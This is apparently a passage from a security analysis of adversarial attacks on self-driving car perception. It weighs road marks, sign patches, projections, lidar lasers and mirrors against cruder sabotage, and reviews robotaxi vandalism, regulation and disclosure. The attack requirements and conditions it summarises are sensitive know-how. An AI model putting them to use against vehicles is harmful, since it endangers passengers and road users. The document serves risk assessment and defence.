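| Marks on the road | Access to the car's computer or lane model | Strips or a large printed sheet | Short visit, on the road itself | Yes, can look like a repair | Missing lane lines, for small marks | Production car with 2018 software entered the oncoming lane |
| Projected or on-screen image | None | Projector, or control of a screen | Whole attack | Briefly | Darkness, for projections | Production car stopped for a sign in an advertisement |
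| Retroreflective patch | A similar model | Reflective material | Short visit | Hardly noticeable | Headlights and dim light | Two 2024 production cars misread signs at 5 km/h |
| Infrared or flickering light on a sign | A similar model or its scores | Light source near the sign | Whole attack | Hardly or not at all | Dim light; for infrared, no camera filter | Mostly research models, with images from a moving car |
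| Laser aimed at a lidar | The lidar model, sometimes its timing | Costly custom device | Whole attack | Beam invisible, device visible | Line of sight, type of lidar | Moving car at 60 km/h; open-source system at up to 15 km/h |
| Mirror | Roughly where the car will pass | Mirror | Short visit, if the mirror is fixed | Yes | Position and angle | Open-source system in a real car at low speed |
| Screen on the vehicle ahead | The driving model or a similar one | Second vehicle with a screen | Whole route | Yes, looks like advertising | Heavy rain stops it | Simulation and a toy-sized car |

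All the production cars that accelerated, steered or braked wrongly in these tests were Teslas with hardware and software from 2020 or earlier. The only errors shown in newer cars were wrong or missing signs on the dashboard. None of the tests involved a commercial robotaxi. In the lidar study, software was not driving the vehicle in the 60 km/h tests, and the vehicle that crashed was moving at 5 km/h.

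Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can learn about a car. In their dirty-road study, Sato and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy or rent the victim's model of car and reverse-engineer its software, and they cite Keen Lab's work on a Tesla as proof that this is possible. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody has a method of doing this that works on commercial systems in general, so they consider patterns computed on public models the most realistic threat. Even without the software, an attacker who owns the car can learn from watching how it responds to a sign. Robotaxis are harder to study because companies such as Waymo do not sell their cars.

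*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that speed limit signs altered without inside knowledge of the target caused consistent errors by a commercial car in real driving. This is good evidence for that car but weak evidence for others, since only 6.67% of the combinations worked when Wang and colleagues tried published patterns on four cars.

### Cheaper ways to do the same harm

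*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions why someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction would use a computed pattern. Knocking over the stop sign or covering it with a bag takes no knowledge of machine learning, works against every model and does not depend on light, distance or angle. A computed pattern takes expertise and may fail on the software the car actually runs.

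Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a junction where the stop sign is missing, either by using a map or by watching for crossing traffic. The same precaution protects it when a patch hides the sign, which is a strong argument against treating hiding attacks as a special danger. The argument doesn't cover false signs, because a car that is ready for missing signs may still obey one that should not be there. But an attacker could get the same result by putting a genuine sign in the wrong place.

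Making a car stop is easier still. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), researchers looked for situations where planning software becomes too cautious, and limited the attacker to ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes and bicycles parked at the roadside. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a sensor, since the car can detect the box correctly and still overreact. The researchers chose these objects because they look harmless and because using them seemed more realistic than tampering with the car.

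Most cars with driver assistance have a driver who can take over, and this is Tesla's main reply to the lane attacks. McAfee's own head of threat research, Steve Povolny, called it "quite improbable" in 2020 that attackers would use the tape trick before cars were truly autonomous. According to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, the trick worked only if the driver switched on the assistance function in a certain sequence as the car reached the sign.

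Laser attacks on lidar cost the most to mount. Sato and colleagues concede that their device is costly, and their attack assumes a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes spoofing as hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because the attacker has to keep the beam on the sensor. However, that paper proposes hiding malware inside the lidar instead, so its argument depends partly on spoofing being weak, and the earlier 60 km/h tests had already shown that aiming at a moving car is feasible. A mirror avoids the expense because it needs no transmitter, but it is visible to anyone nearby.

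### Why an attacker might still choose perception

Cars of one model often run the same software, so a pattern that fools one may well fool the others. Robotaxi fleets are especially uniform. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo's recall followed several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Nobody had attacked those cars, but the recall shows how many cars can share one weakness.

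Scale spreads the cost of designing a pattern, but somebody still has to put up every copy. If the design costs D, the attacker uses it at n sites, and each copy costs c to put up, then

cost per site = D / n + c

Knocking over a sign also costs about c and needs no design, so a patch can come close to that cost but not fall below it. A patch also affects fewer people. If a junction has 5,000 vehicles a day and 2% of them have a system that the patch fools half the time, the patch misleads 50 vehicles a day, and most of those have a driver who can read the sign. A missing sign affects all 5,000 drivers. Someone who only wants to cause a crash therefore has little reason to design a patch.

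A uniform fleet also helps the defender, because one software update can protect every car, and the company may notice that its cars keep making the same mistake in the same place.

Advertising screens could make such attacks more likely, because one altered advertisement might appear in many places at once. But the attacker would first have to break into the network that supplies the screens, an ordinary computer crime against which there are separate defences.

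Perception attacks make more sense for someone who specifically wants automated cars to fail. Sato and colleagues note that lidar spoofing, unlike throwing rocks or shooting at a robotaxi, attacks the driving technology directly, so an attacker might use it to damage a service's reputation. A car that drives into a pedestrian looks like the company's failure in a way that a window smashed by a vandal does not. If someone found the spoofing device, though, the blame would shift to the attacker. Sato and colleagues offer reputational damage as a possible motive and have no evidence that anyone has acted on it.

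Other attackers might want to target one particular car. *SLAP* (2020) points out that a sticker is a poor tool for this because it misleads every passing car that has the same weakness and would make passengers suspicious. The paper instead studies briefly projecting a pattern of light onto the sign. The attacker does not have to touch the sign, but needs a line of sight to it and has to be nearby at the right moment.

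*Beyond Crash* adds motives that do not involve a collision. An attacker who can steer a driverless car might divert a passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash or a politically sensitive traveller. The reward for such crimes is obvious, but the attack needs a second vehicle in front of the target for the whole journey, and the evidence comes from simulation and a toy-sized car. Blocking the target's path would be far simpler for a robber, so diverting the car has an advantage only if the victim doesn't notice.

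Robotaxis now meet the condition in Povolny's forecast. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about four million a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Their passengers cannot take over the driving, as Tesla expects its drivers to do, so these cars lack that safeguard. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who was helpless and in danger while vandals attacked the Waymo. On the other hand, robotaxis have several kinds of sensor and detailed maps, which most private cars lack. These add other safeguards, but no published attack has tested them on a commercial robotaxi.

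The low transfer rate is only partly reassuring, because the tests behind it involved only hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues calculated how the hiding and appearing attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* would perform against six unfamiliar detectors if a car remembered the signs it detected. The hiding attack would succeed 12.4% of the time and the appearing attack 64.2%. These are calculations for research models, but they suggest that a false sign is a more realistic threat to today's cars than a hidden one. The argument about fallen stop signs also does not cover false signs.

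### Incidents up to December 2026

People interfere with robotaxis, mostly by crude means. According to Stumpf, police in Denver believe one man has caused at least 30 incidents since Waymo launched its service there in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the man pulls his car in front of a Waymo, hems it in with traffic cones and throws eggs at it. The cars treat cones as marking an area they must not enter.

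Waymo put its loss at about $2,000, which is less than $70 per incident if it covers all 30, or about $290 if it covers only the seven in October. A spokesman said there was no damage and therefore probably no crime, but the authorities are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him.

His motive is unknown. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car's registration leads to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. That fits a grudge against driverless taxis but could be a coincidence.

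As far as the reports show, the cars correctly detected real cones and obeyed them. *Too Afraid to Drive* anticipated this kind of interference, which required neither a model nor a printer. Tangermann also mentions protesters who stopped Waymos by blocking their cameras with cones. That attacks a sensor, but the car can detect that its view is blocked. A patch or phantom instead causes the car to misinterpret a clear image.

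Other cases were plain violence. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, an incident that a bystander had filmed (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). Tangermann also lists slashed tyres, graffiti and cars set on fire during riots.

A December 2026 news search for Waymo together with vandalism, sensors and lasers returned reports like these, but no deliberate attack with a patch, a projection or a laser outside research. This does not rule out such attacks, because the search did not cover incident databases and its terms did not cover other robotaxi companies or private cars.

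Even a thorough search could miss cases, because a successful attack might look like an ordinary driving error. If each attack had a 5% chance of being recognised and reported, the chance of finding no reports would be about 36% after 20 attacks (0.95^20) and less than one in 10,000 after 200. A complete search that found no reports would therefore make frequent attacks unlikely but would not rule out a few.

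The same bias affects the comparison with cruder methods, because eggs, fires and cones attract cameras and reporters, while a computed sticker might not. Still, the known cases support the sceptics on one point, in that people angry enough to act against robotaxis, and whose methods became public, used things they could buy in a supermarket or hardware shop.

### Guidance and regulation

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, treats sensor manipulation as a cybersecurity matter. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers to consider the risks of altered road signs, lidar and radar jamming or spoofing, blinded cameras, false satellite positioning signals and inputs that trigger false detections in machine-learning systems. Its footnotes cite McAfee's tape test, Keen Lab's Tesla report and the lidar work of Petit and colleagues.

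NHTSA's guidance is voluntary. The agency asks companies to "consider" the risks to sensors, but doesn't specify a test or an acceptable failure rate. More demandingly, it recommends that manufacturers remove unreasonable risks to safety-critical systems or reduce them to an acceptable level, and use layers of protection against the remaining risks. NHTSA also wants vehicles to respond safely when an attack succeeds, which is sensible for patches because companies can't prevent people from putting stickers on signs.

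UN Regulation 155, which applies in the European Union and some other countries, makes cybersecurity part of type approval, the official check that a new type of vehicle has to pass before sale. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and monitor for attacks once the cars are on the road. They must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. Those reports might record attacks that never reach the news.

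The regulation lists interference with sensors as an example threat, which clearly covers a laser aimed at a lidar. A sticker on a stop sign is a less clear case, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting a vehicle's electrical and electronic components from threats, and the sticker touches none of them. A manufacturer could reasonably include it because the camera is such a component.

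In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted global rules for automated driving that rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe enough. The operating conditions in the draft rules do not mention tampering, so whether a safety case has to cover altered signs may depend on what the approval authority asks for.

### Disclosure and the companies' replies

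Researchers commonly warn manufacturers before they publish. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars they tested, and Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

Tesla treated the software flaw in Keen Lab's 2019 report very differently from the attacks that altered the road. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Tesla as saying that it had already fixed the main vulnerability, which gave remote control of the steering, with updates in 2017 and 2018. Tesla dismissed the other findings because they required someone to alter the car's surroundings. It pays up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws, but this report did not qualify for an award.

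Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, agreed with Tesla and compared the stickers to a booby trap. He argued that it would be extremely difficult to set a limit on what a car should withstand if people may alter the road on purpose. Whoever lays a trap is responsible for it, but the comparison is less convincing as an argument about car design, because worn paint and patched tarmac can produce similar marks by accident. A car that checks for implausible lanes would handle both kinds of marks. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, drew the opposite conclusion from McAfee's test. She called such attacks dangerous because an attacker needs no access to the car's systems: "you just have to access the world that we're in".

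Mobileye told Claims Journal that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other data, such as maps compiled from many cars. But for 12 of the 13 private-car brands known to offer sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found only the camera mentioned as a source. Websites and manuals leave out many technical details, so some of these cars may also use a map.

Wang and colleagues also kept the car names secret to protect the companies. This makes it harder for an attacker to pick a vulnerable model, but owners cannot find out whether they drive the car that missed the STOP sign, and outsiders cannot check whether its maker has fixed the problem.
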